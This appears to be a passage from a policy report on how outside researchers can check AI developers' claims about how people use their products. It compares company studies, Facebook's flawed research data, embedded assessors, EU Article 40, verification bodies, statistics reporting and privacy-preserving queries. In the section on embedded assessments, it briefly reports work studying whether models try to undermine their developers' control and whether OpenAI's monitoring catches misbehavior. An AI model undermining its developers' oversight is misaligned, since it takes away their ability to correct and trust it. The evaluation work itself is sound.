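Academics can take part in this kind of research without being paid. David Deming of Harvard, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, says in The Context Window's *I Read the AI Usage Reports* that no AI lab has ever paid him. He also finds that the studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree far more than they differ. That is mildly reassuring because the three companies are rivals, but they use similar methods and have similar interests, so they could all miss the same things.

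The Codex paper charts growth by type of user as multiples of the number of users on August 1, 2025, without giving that number. A hundredfold increase could mean growth from 100 users to 10,000, or from 10,000 to a million. OpenAI has an ordinary reason to hide user counts from competitors, but without them readers can't compare the growth with the company's revenue.

The paper reports that fewer than 1% of active individual users had tried Codex in the past four weeks, and that about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once. An advertisement would probably have left these findings out. The paper also includes its classifier prompts and warns against treating OpenAI's staff as typical. I find it credible on what it measures. The bigger gap is that it counts the work people give to Codex but not how often they reject the result.

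### What unflattering results show

The companies have published other findings that could hurt their public image. OpenAI's economists concluded that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. Anthropic said that its August 2025 figure had overstated the speed of change, and showed that a different model would have produced a lower figure. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations for users whose judgment the AI might be distorting, and found some.

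Both companies have also released aggregate data sets and many of their prompts. Anthropic says that understanding AI's effects on society is "too big a job for AI companies alone", and its agreements with the three outside research groups let them publish results inconvenient for Anthropic.

All of this is evidence that the companies don't withhold everything that makes them look bad, but it doesn't show how much they leave out. A reader who has seen five unflattering results doesn't know whether the company found six in total or fifty.

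Publication is also voluntary, so the company can stop publishing a useful series. The Economic Index, for example, stopped giving an overall automation share for Claude.ai in its main text after the January 2026 edition. There is no sign that Anthropic was hiding anything, but readers could no longer follow the percentage.

How reassuring is it, then, if a developer reports no worrying change? The public will hear of such a change only if the company looks for it, detects it and publishes it:

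chance of a report = chance of looking × chance of detecting × chance of publishing

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a worrying change has occurred. If the company would certainly look for it and detect it, and would publish it 80% of the time, then hearing nothing should lower the reader's estimate to about 17%. But suppose there is only a 50% chance that the company would look, and a 50% chance that its classifier would detect the change. The chance of a report falls to 20%, and hearing nothing lowers the reader's estimate only to 44%. (Both results assume that the company never reports a change that didn't happen.)

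The company is equally willing to publish in both cases. The sceptical argument therefore applies even to an honest company if it didn't ask the right question or used a classifier that missed the answer.

### Facebook's missing users

Social media companies have already run into these problems. Facebook gave a research group called Social Science One data on how people interacted with links, for studies of misinformation. The company had said the data covered all its US users. In September 2021, it admitted that the data covered only about half of them, those whose activity made their political leanings clear (Alba, 2021, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*).

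Researchers had been using Facebook's data for two years. Some said they had lost months of work, and one worried that Facebook was undermining them on purpose (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Cody Buntain, a member of the group, said they "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

The error actually made Facebook look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to their study of the data, compared it with a representative panel from the measurement company Nielsen. These are their estimates of the share of clicks on Facebook links that went to fake news in December 2018:

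| Data | Fake news |
|---|---|
| Facebook's original data | 10% |
| Facebook's corrected data | 7% |
| Nielsen's representative panel | 2.5% |

Fixing the error removed three percentage points, but the corrected figure was still nearly three times the panel's. Allen and colleagues trace the remaining difference to Facebook's exclusion of links with fewer than 100 public shares, because people were more likely to share fake news publicly than to share other links they saw. This cutoff, which Facebook had disclosed, distorted the result more than the hidden error did. The minimum group sizes in AI usage data could have a similar effect if some kinds of delegation tend to form smaller clusters than others.

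The episode is evidence that a company's errors do not always favour the company, and that they can last for years even when many capable people use the data and the company has no obvious reason to want them.

### Independence by permission

Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave outsiders a much larger role in its studies of the 2020 US election. Academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The academic lead authors had final control over the papers' content. They took no money from Meta, which described them as having "full operational and intellectual independence" in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

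Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership for more than 500 hours. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project was not a model for the future because it had "independence by permission". He explained this conclusion in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

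Wagner thinks that to be truly independent, researchers need some funding from outside the company, access to the raw data, insiders who can teach them how the platform works, and control over the order of their work. Meta's project fell short on most of these. Meta paid for the study, though the academics took no salary. They could check the code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but they couldn't have the raw data on their own computers. Wagner says academics often get such access by becoming temporary employees, which the team had refused to do. Researchers may therefore have to choose between financial independence from a company and close access to its data.

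Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew. Meta refused one team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data after all, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner can't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Either way, the academics missed data because they hadn't known exactly what to ask for.

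Meta also guided the order in which the papers came out. The first four included experiments that its researchers had expected to show little effect, so the early headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for political polarization. Wagner says the order may have an innocent explanation, because experiments are quicker to analyze. He also says that Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, made claims about the results that went beyond the papers.

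From around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's news feed to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news, according to University College Dublin. One of the experiments was then comparing that feed with a chronological one. Its published conclusions didn't account for the changes, so readers could easily have mistaken the emergency feed for the normal one. Similarly, an AI developer could change, during a study, how often its agent asks for permission, and so make people look more or less careful than they usually are.

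Anthropic's outside studies have the same weakness. The researchers chose their own questions but never saw the conversations, and Anthropic decides whether there will be more such studies. Permission can end abruptly, as an early case at Facebook shows. According to Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies the internet, a researcher named Albright used Facebook's CrowdTangle tool to study activity on the site. Soon after he published his findings, Facebook announced that it had "fixed a bug" in the tool, and nobody else could repeat his work.

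### Checks that need no permission

Outsiders have some ways to test usage claims without the developer's help. The easiest is to compare a company's publications with each other. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered Facebook's missing users by comparing the researchers' data with figures that Facebook had released about its most popular posts. This method can catch a careless error, but not one that affects both publications in the same way.

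Three other checks use records that the developer either doesn't control or can't easily misstate:

| Record | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audited revenue | Growth in paid use that is much faster or slower than the company says | Free use, and who makes the decisions |
| Computing use | Claims about volume that the company's chips couldn't support | Small changes, and the purpose of the work |
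| Customers' own records | A fall in review, edits or refusals | Customers who keep their records private |

Auditors check a company's revenue but usually not its statistics on how people use its products. For customers who pay by the token, the two should roughly agree:

API revenue ≈ tokens sold × average price per token

If API revenue doubles while the average price per token halves, customers have bought about four times as many tokens. A developer that claimed usage had grown twentyfold, or not at all, would need to explain the discrepancy. This check is weaker for subscriptions, because someone who moves all their work from a chatbot to an agent may still pay the same monthly fee. Sales through cloud providers also complicate it, because a developer may count the customer's full payment as revenue or only its own share, so a change of accounting method can look like a change in use.

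A developer's computing capacity limits how many tokens its models can generate. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two calculations per output token for each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 200 billion calculations per token. A chip that manages 300 trillion useful calculations a second could generate at most 1,500 tokens a second, and 100,000 such chips could generate about 13 trillion a day. If the developer had only those chips and claimed to generate 50 trillion tokens a day, an outsider could reasonably doubt the claim.

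Outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from purchases, buildings and power supplies, and they rarely know how many the company reserves for training. The estimate could be several times too high or too low, which makes it too imprecise to detect a five-point change in the automation share. Token counts can also rise without people delegating more work. Epoch AI points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tend to give longer responses.

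Of the three kinds of record (revenue, computing and the employer's own), only the employer's could show whether the loan officer still reads her files. A bank that stores its API requests could also test the classifier directly on real business use by labeling those requests with the developer's published prompt and comparing the result with a hand count.

Getting enough customers to take part is difficult. Banks with embarrassing records have the most reason to refuse, so a study of volunteers would probably make oversight look better than it is. Public bodies are more promising, since freedom-of-information laws can require them to release some records. If thirty city housing offices used the same agent and most had stopped overturning its recommendations, a researcher could discover this without the developer's logs.

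## Ways to give outsiders access to usage data

An outsider who wants a random sample of a developer's conversations needs either the developer's permission or a law that requires access. So far, outsiders have gained more access through permission than through law. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude use. The company believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

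### Anthropic's pilot with three research groups

Anthropic's partners were Stanford's SALT Lab, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, and METR. Anthropic says it chose groups with expertise that its own team lacked. It also already had relationships with them and trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot. Relying on existing relationships makes sense for a first attempt, but it would be a poor rule for a permanent program because it would probably exclude Anthropic's harshest critics.

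The partnerships began in February 2026, and each study went through the same steps:

1. The researchers wrote a proposal and a list of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's staff helped them put the questions into a form that the tool could handle.
2. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, and the researchers could then revise them.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
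4. Anthropic ran it on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford each had a separate sample from Claude.ai, and METR had one from Claude Code.
5. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and redacted or removed some, giving the researchers a brief reason each time.
6. The researchers received the remaining descriptions and counts, and had about 60 days to analyze them and share a draft.

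Anthropic removed or redacted only a small part of the open-ended results:

| Group | Clusters affected | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford row leaves out one question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely because of its wording.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which data to release. The researchers had the final say over their conclusions, and the contracts state that they can publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. After reading the drafts, Anthropic asked for some corrections to the descriptions of its tool. It has also published the exact results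 each group received, so anyone can redo the analysis from there.

The last two grounds could be a problem in a less friendly partnership, because a company could call almost any unwelcome figure confidential or dispute its accuracy. There is no sign that Anthropic did this in the pilot, but an outsider who found something damaging would depend on how the company interpreted those grounds.

Anthropic says it ran the pilot because neither the labs' published analyses nor the public collections are enough for independent research. It writes that "Real oversight needs external researchers asking their own questions." Of the three groups, Stanford asked the questions closest to delegation. Oxford studied how people feel during conversations and found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm. METR is estimating how much time coding agents save, and its early results suggest that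 newer models save more. Oxford and METR were still working on their papers in August.

The company describes the pilot as slow by its usual standards, resource-intensive and harder than it had expected, but does not say how much it cost. It paid for all the runs. Computing was probably a minor expense. Tamkin and colleagues reported a cost of $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, and at that rate a run of 250,000 would cost about $120. The pilot's models and questions may have made its runs several times more expensive, but the main expense would still have been people's time for rewording questions, legal review and reading every cluster.

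If so, repeating a study should take much less work than starting a new one. Anthropic could run Stanford's questions again every spring on a fresh random sample, with the same classifier, and publish how the results changed. This would give the public a trend based on questions that an outside group designed. Anthropic has invited other researchers to apply but is still deciding whether and how far to expand the program.

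### What the pilot's researchers could not do

The loan officer in the earlier example could not have appeared in any of the three studies, because Anthropic took conversations only from its Free, Pro and Max plans and excluded all data from Team, Enterprise and API customers. For Claude Code, it also limited the sample to people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models.

Each study also covered a single period. METR's period included the release of a new Claude model, so METR can compare use just before and after the release. But two months is too short to show whether people are gradually handing over more of their judgment.

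The outside researchers couldn't see the raw logs or run queries themselves. If a group had found that the AI worked alone in 18% of conversations and wanted to know how many of those involved a decision about another person, it would have needed a new question, another privacy review and another run. Anthropic says that repeated reviews would have made the studies infeasible. Its own researchers don't have that limit, so the outside researchers had a weaker version of the tool.

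### Assessors who work inside the companies

Researchers who spend months inside a company can follow up on a surprising result. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement in October. Six people from METR have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR is free to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

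An earlier assessment shows how much redaction can matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including data on AI use. The project's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to tell readers about the redactions and list what it couldn't discuss.

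METR also published a conclusion that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an agreement with four groups. Their assignments differ a lot:

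- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and it expects to test the company's monitoring as well.
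- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An assessor who learned of unused data from a passing remark, as the academics at Meta did, might need OpenAI's confirmation before telling anyone.

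Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

A deeper objection would apply even if a company kept every promise. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with banks is weak here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Still, an assessor without legal power can embarrass a company by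 publishing, and a captured evaluator would probably leave out comments like METR's on the redactions.

The more immediate limitation is that none of the assessments announced so far is meant to find out whether customers are letting agents decide more. They cover how the models behave, how well the companies control them, and how much the models speed up AI research. An embedded assessor with a wider brief could still be very useful, because they could uncover unpublished measurements, which outside studies of released data cannot do. For example, they could ask whether the company had tracked how often customers reject its agents' proposals, and report any worrying results over time that it had never published.

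An outside assessor could probably measure delegation without the company revealing how its models work. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes experiments in which small networks were trained to carry out three kinds of audit with varying access, data and computing power. Seeing a model's internal workings mattered most for catching a developer who had swapped the model's real answers for others. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access. Measuring delegation is probably more like the second task, because it mainly involves labeling and counting conversations.

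METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the AI agents they use internally, which shows that rival companies will take part in a joint exercise. If they answered the same questions about their customers' use of AI, readers could compare the companies using one set of definitions.

### A legal right for researchers

Every arrangement above depends on a company's consent. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act instead lets researchers studying risks to society obtain non-public data without that consent. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

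A researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, and that the request is "necessary for, and proportionate to" the research. It then sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative. The regulator then decides whether to change the request. The researcher must publish the results free of charge and doesn't need the platform's approval to do so.

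Applied to AI, this would let outside researchers choose the questions instead of the developer. A labor economist could ask for the monthly share of agents' proposals that users refuse, and the developer couldn't decline merely because it preferred not to share the figure. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, want lawmakers to mandate access to platform data on this model so that researchers can study coordinated political messages written by AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, use Article 40 as a precedent for settling disputes between evaluators and companies.

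Article 40 has been slow to give researchers access to data. The Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but researchers could not apply for non-public data until October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It had also reached a preliminary finding that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome. An AI developer that wanted to delay could create similar obstacles, and by the time a regulator ruled against it, the year researchers wanted to study might be long past.

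Private chats are also more sensitive than most of what people post on a platform. Someone who asks Claude about a bankruptcy has not agreed to let a university see the conversation. A law could entitle researchers to counts rather than text, but they would then have trouble checking the labels, as the pilot's partners did.

Article 40 covers an AI product only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT's search feature could qualify, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of it in the EU in 2025. But designation would cover a service for the general public, not a bank's requests through an API.

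US law provides even less access. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed eight enacted and proposed US frameworks on verification and auditing as of October 2026, and none requires a developer to publish usage data or give researchers access to it. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. The law would not require a report if a bank's loan officers stopped reading their files.

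### Licensed verification organizations

Most of the frameworks in that survey concern independent verification organizations. A government or another official body would license these expert groups to check whether an AI system meets a set of requirements. The idea has support from both parties in the US, and several states have acted on it:

| State | What the law does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Has a state commission study the idea | April 2026 |
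| Connecticut | Sets up a pilot with up to five organizations | May 2026 |
| Illinois | Requires yearly outside audits of large developers | July 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| California | Lets organizations earn an official designation | September 2026 |

California doesn't require any company to hire a designated organization. Illinois requires audits, and the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require assessments every six months, but both are for catastrophic risks. Neither would cover a slow shift from people to AI in approving loans.

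Kalkar and colleagues want a wider remit, which would be much better for measuring how much work is delegated to AI. They distinguish "upstream" information, which the developer holds about how it built the model, from "downstream" information about what happens when people use it, including operating logs, complaints and records of how people oversee the system. An organization that examined the bank could therefore compare the agent's recommendations with the loan officer's decisions, which neither the developer nor an ordinary usage study can do.

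The proposed procedure begins with a written plan that states the question, the evidence needed and the methods. If the company objects to a request for data, it has to suggest an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If the data never arrive, the organization that requested them reports that it could not reach a conclusion, which removes the advantage of withholding evidence. The company and the licensing body would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits.

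They cite Michigan's unemployment agency as an example of what can go wrong without such powers. The agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from the system it used. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely answers, which hampered later audits. A bank that rents its agent from a developer could easily end up in the same position.

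The obvious weakness is that qualified evaluators are scarce. Kalkar and colleagues say that existing evaluators overlap heavily with the staff and current contractors of leading AI companies, and often share their views about which risks matter, which a license would not change. Kalkar and colleagues also work for organizations that do or promote AI evaluation, so their field would benefit from the expansion they recommend, though they acknowledge that much of the system does not exist yet.

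Verification is also better suited to checking whether a bank's process meets a standard than to measuring whether people across the economy are making fewer decisions themselves. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should apply only to the system and setting that the organization examined. Many such findings could still be informative, especially if the organizations shared anonymous totals as the proposal suggests, but the banks that undergo review would not be a random sample of banks.

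### Compulsory reports to a statistics agency

Governments already collect figures from companies that would prefer not to share them. American banks, for example, file a standard report on their finances every quarter. A law could require every large AI developer to file a similar report on usage, with definitions written by a government agency.

An invented form might ask for these figures, separately for chat, agents and the API:

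- the number of users, conversations and output tokens
- the share of conversations in each category of a common classifier
- how often users refused an agent's request for permission
- the share of business accounts with automatic approval switched on
- the classifier's error rates on a fixed test set.

The first item alone would show whether people were moving their work from chat to agents, which Anthropic's samples can't show. A company would have to submit the form every quarter, so it couldn't stop publishing a series when the results became awkward.

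So few companies would fill in the form that a published total could reveal one company's figures to another. Suppose only two developers sell a certain kind of agent, and the agency reports that customers used 100 trillion tokens. A developer that sold 60 trillion would know that its rival sold 40 trillion. Statistics agencies usually withhold totals in such cases, so the most interesting numbers might never be published. The agency could publish shares instead of totals, or wait a year before publishing, but a year's delay would make the series less useful as a warning.

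The company would also still do the counting. A legal penalty for false reports discourages lying, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as a faulty classifier or the errors in Facebook's data on its users. An agency would need people who could inspect the method and order a recount.

The closest US proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, is narrower. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner in November 2025, it would require large employers to report layoffs and other job changes due to AI to the Department of Labor. These reports would help show where AI had replaced people, but they would miss the loan officer, because she still has her job.

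### Conversations that users donate

People can give researchers their own conversations without needing the developer's permission. Chatbots commonly let users download their history, and EU data-protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Researchers can recruit volunteers, as Rutgers University did, or offer free use of a chatbot in exchange for the conversations, as WildChat did.

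Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *SHARECHAT* by searching the Internet Archive for links to conversations that users had made public. They collected 142,808 conversations from five chatbots. Users decided to share only after the conversation was over. Yan and colleagues argue that this avoids a problem with WildChat, whose users knew from the start that researchers would read what they wrote and may have behaved better as a result.

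That is an advantage, but it replaces one bias with another. People make a conversation public because it is funny, useful or impressive, and few would post one about whether to leave their husband. Also, only 946 of the conversations are with Claude. For a share of about 40%, the standard error on a sample that size would be 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the yearly change we are looking for. Even a larger sample couldn't show a trend, because the collection lists no dates for the Claude conversations.

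Donation from a steady group of volunteers looks more promising, because researchers can follow the same people over time. Suppose 1,000 volunteers share all their usage data for two years, and the changes in how much they delegate from the first year to the second have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average change would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the study could detect a rise of two points. Researchers could also ask the volunteers what they did with the AI's advice, which logs cannot show.

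If volunteers donated their AI conversations to researchers, the results would apply only to the sort of person who agrees to do this. The data would also mostly exclude work, because an employee usually has no right to donate the employer's files. The researchers would hold the text itself, including whatever the volunteers had typed about their friends and patients, so a leak would do more harm than a leak of aggregate figures.

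### Approved queries on data that stays with the company

Outsiders could also run queries on the data without receiving it. OpenMined, a non-profit, builds software for this. In the simplest version, a researcher writes a program and tests it on fake conversations with the same format as the real ones. Someone at the company, or a committee, approves the program. It then runs on the company's servers, and the researcher receives only the final table.

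A stronger version uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. The chip signs a record of which program it ran, so the researcher can confirm that the company didn't alter the query or the answer.

This could show whether individual users delegate more over time, which is the question that privacy has made hardest to answer. A program could count the accounts active in both March 2026 and March 2027 whose share of delegated conversations rose by more than ten percentage points. It would return only that count, so no individual history would leave the company. Each account would add at most one to the count, so random noise could protect all of a person's conversations and not just one. At an ε of 0.1, the noise would hardly matter in a sample of 100,000 accounts.

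Repeated queries are riskier because someone could ask how many accounts had discussed bankruptcy, ask again with one town left out, and subtract to get that town's count. The company would have to set a total privacy budget, so researchers would have to share a limited number of questions, and someone would have to decide whose came first. Annamalai and colleagues' warning also applies, since a researcher who designs a query could plant conversations for it to find.

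A bigger gap is that a secure chip can prove which program ran but not whether the data were complete. If the company had loaded only half its users, as Facebook once did by mistake, the signed record would show no sign of it. As a partial remedy, the company could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's logs at the time. The enclave could later check the data against it, which would reveal whether any records had been removed or changed since, but not whether some had been left out from the start.

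Much of this already exists separately. The ChatGPT study used a clean room, Google's Gemini statistics have a formal privacy guarantee, and outsiders chose the questions in Anthropic's pilot. The companies seem well able to combine these features for a few outside groups. Software could then enforce many of the privacy rules, which would reduce the repeated reviews that made the pilot slow.

### How the routes compare

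The table describes the pilot and the embedded assessments as they are now, and the other routes as their advocates propose them or as a sensible law might set them up.

| Route | Who sets the question | Who draws the sample | Business use covered? | Can someone repeat the study? | Who can block publication? | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Researchers | Anthropic | No | If Anthropic agrees | Anthropic, on four grounds | Low |
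| Embedded assessors | Assessors and company together | Assessors, from what the company opens to them | Not so far | While the agreement lasts | Company can redact parts | High if they can read conversations |
| Law like Article 40 | Researchers, with a regulator's approval | Company, under the regulator's order | Only if the law says so | Yes, after a new request | Not the company | Medium |
| Verification organizations | The organization, within its legal remit | The organization | Yes, where it carries out a review | Yes, at the next review | Not the company | Medium |
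| Statistics agency | Agency | Nobody, since companies count all use | Yes | Yes, every quarter | Agency, to protect companies' secrets | Low |
| Donated conversations | Researchers | Volunteers select themselves | Rarely | Yes, with enough volunteers | Nobody | High, since researchers hold the text |
| Secure queries | Researchers, with approval | The query, from what the company loads | If customers agree | Yes, within the privacy budget | Company, by refusing the query | Low |

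The kinds of access that cover the most people tend to reveal the least about each decision. A statistics agency could count every token that banks' agents produced and still not know whether anyone read the results. A verification organization could find that out at one bank but wouldn't know how typical that bank was. It would make sense to use the agency's statistics to decide where to send the verification organization, for example to the industries in which automatic approval was spreading fastest.

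Secure queries or a repeat of Stanford's study would be the easiest of these to do next year, because neither needs a new law. Both would leave out the bank unless the developer of its AI included business customers. But bank supervisors already have the power to examine how a bank makes lending decisions, so they could ask for the loan officer's override rate without a new AI law.
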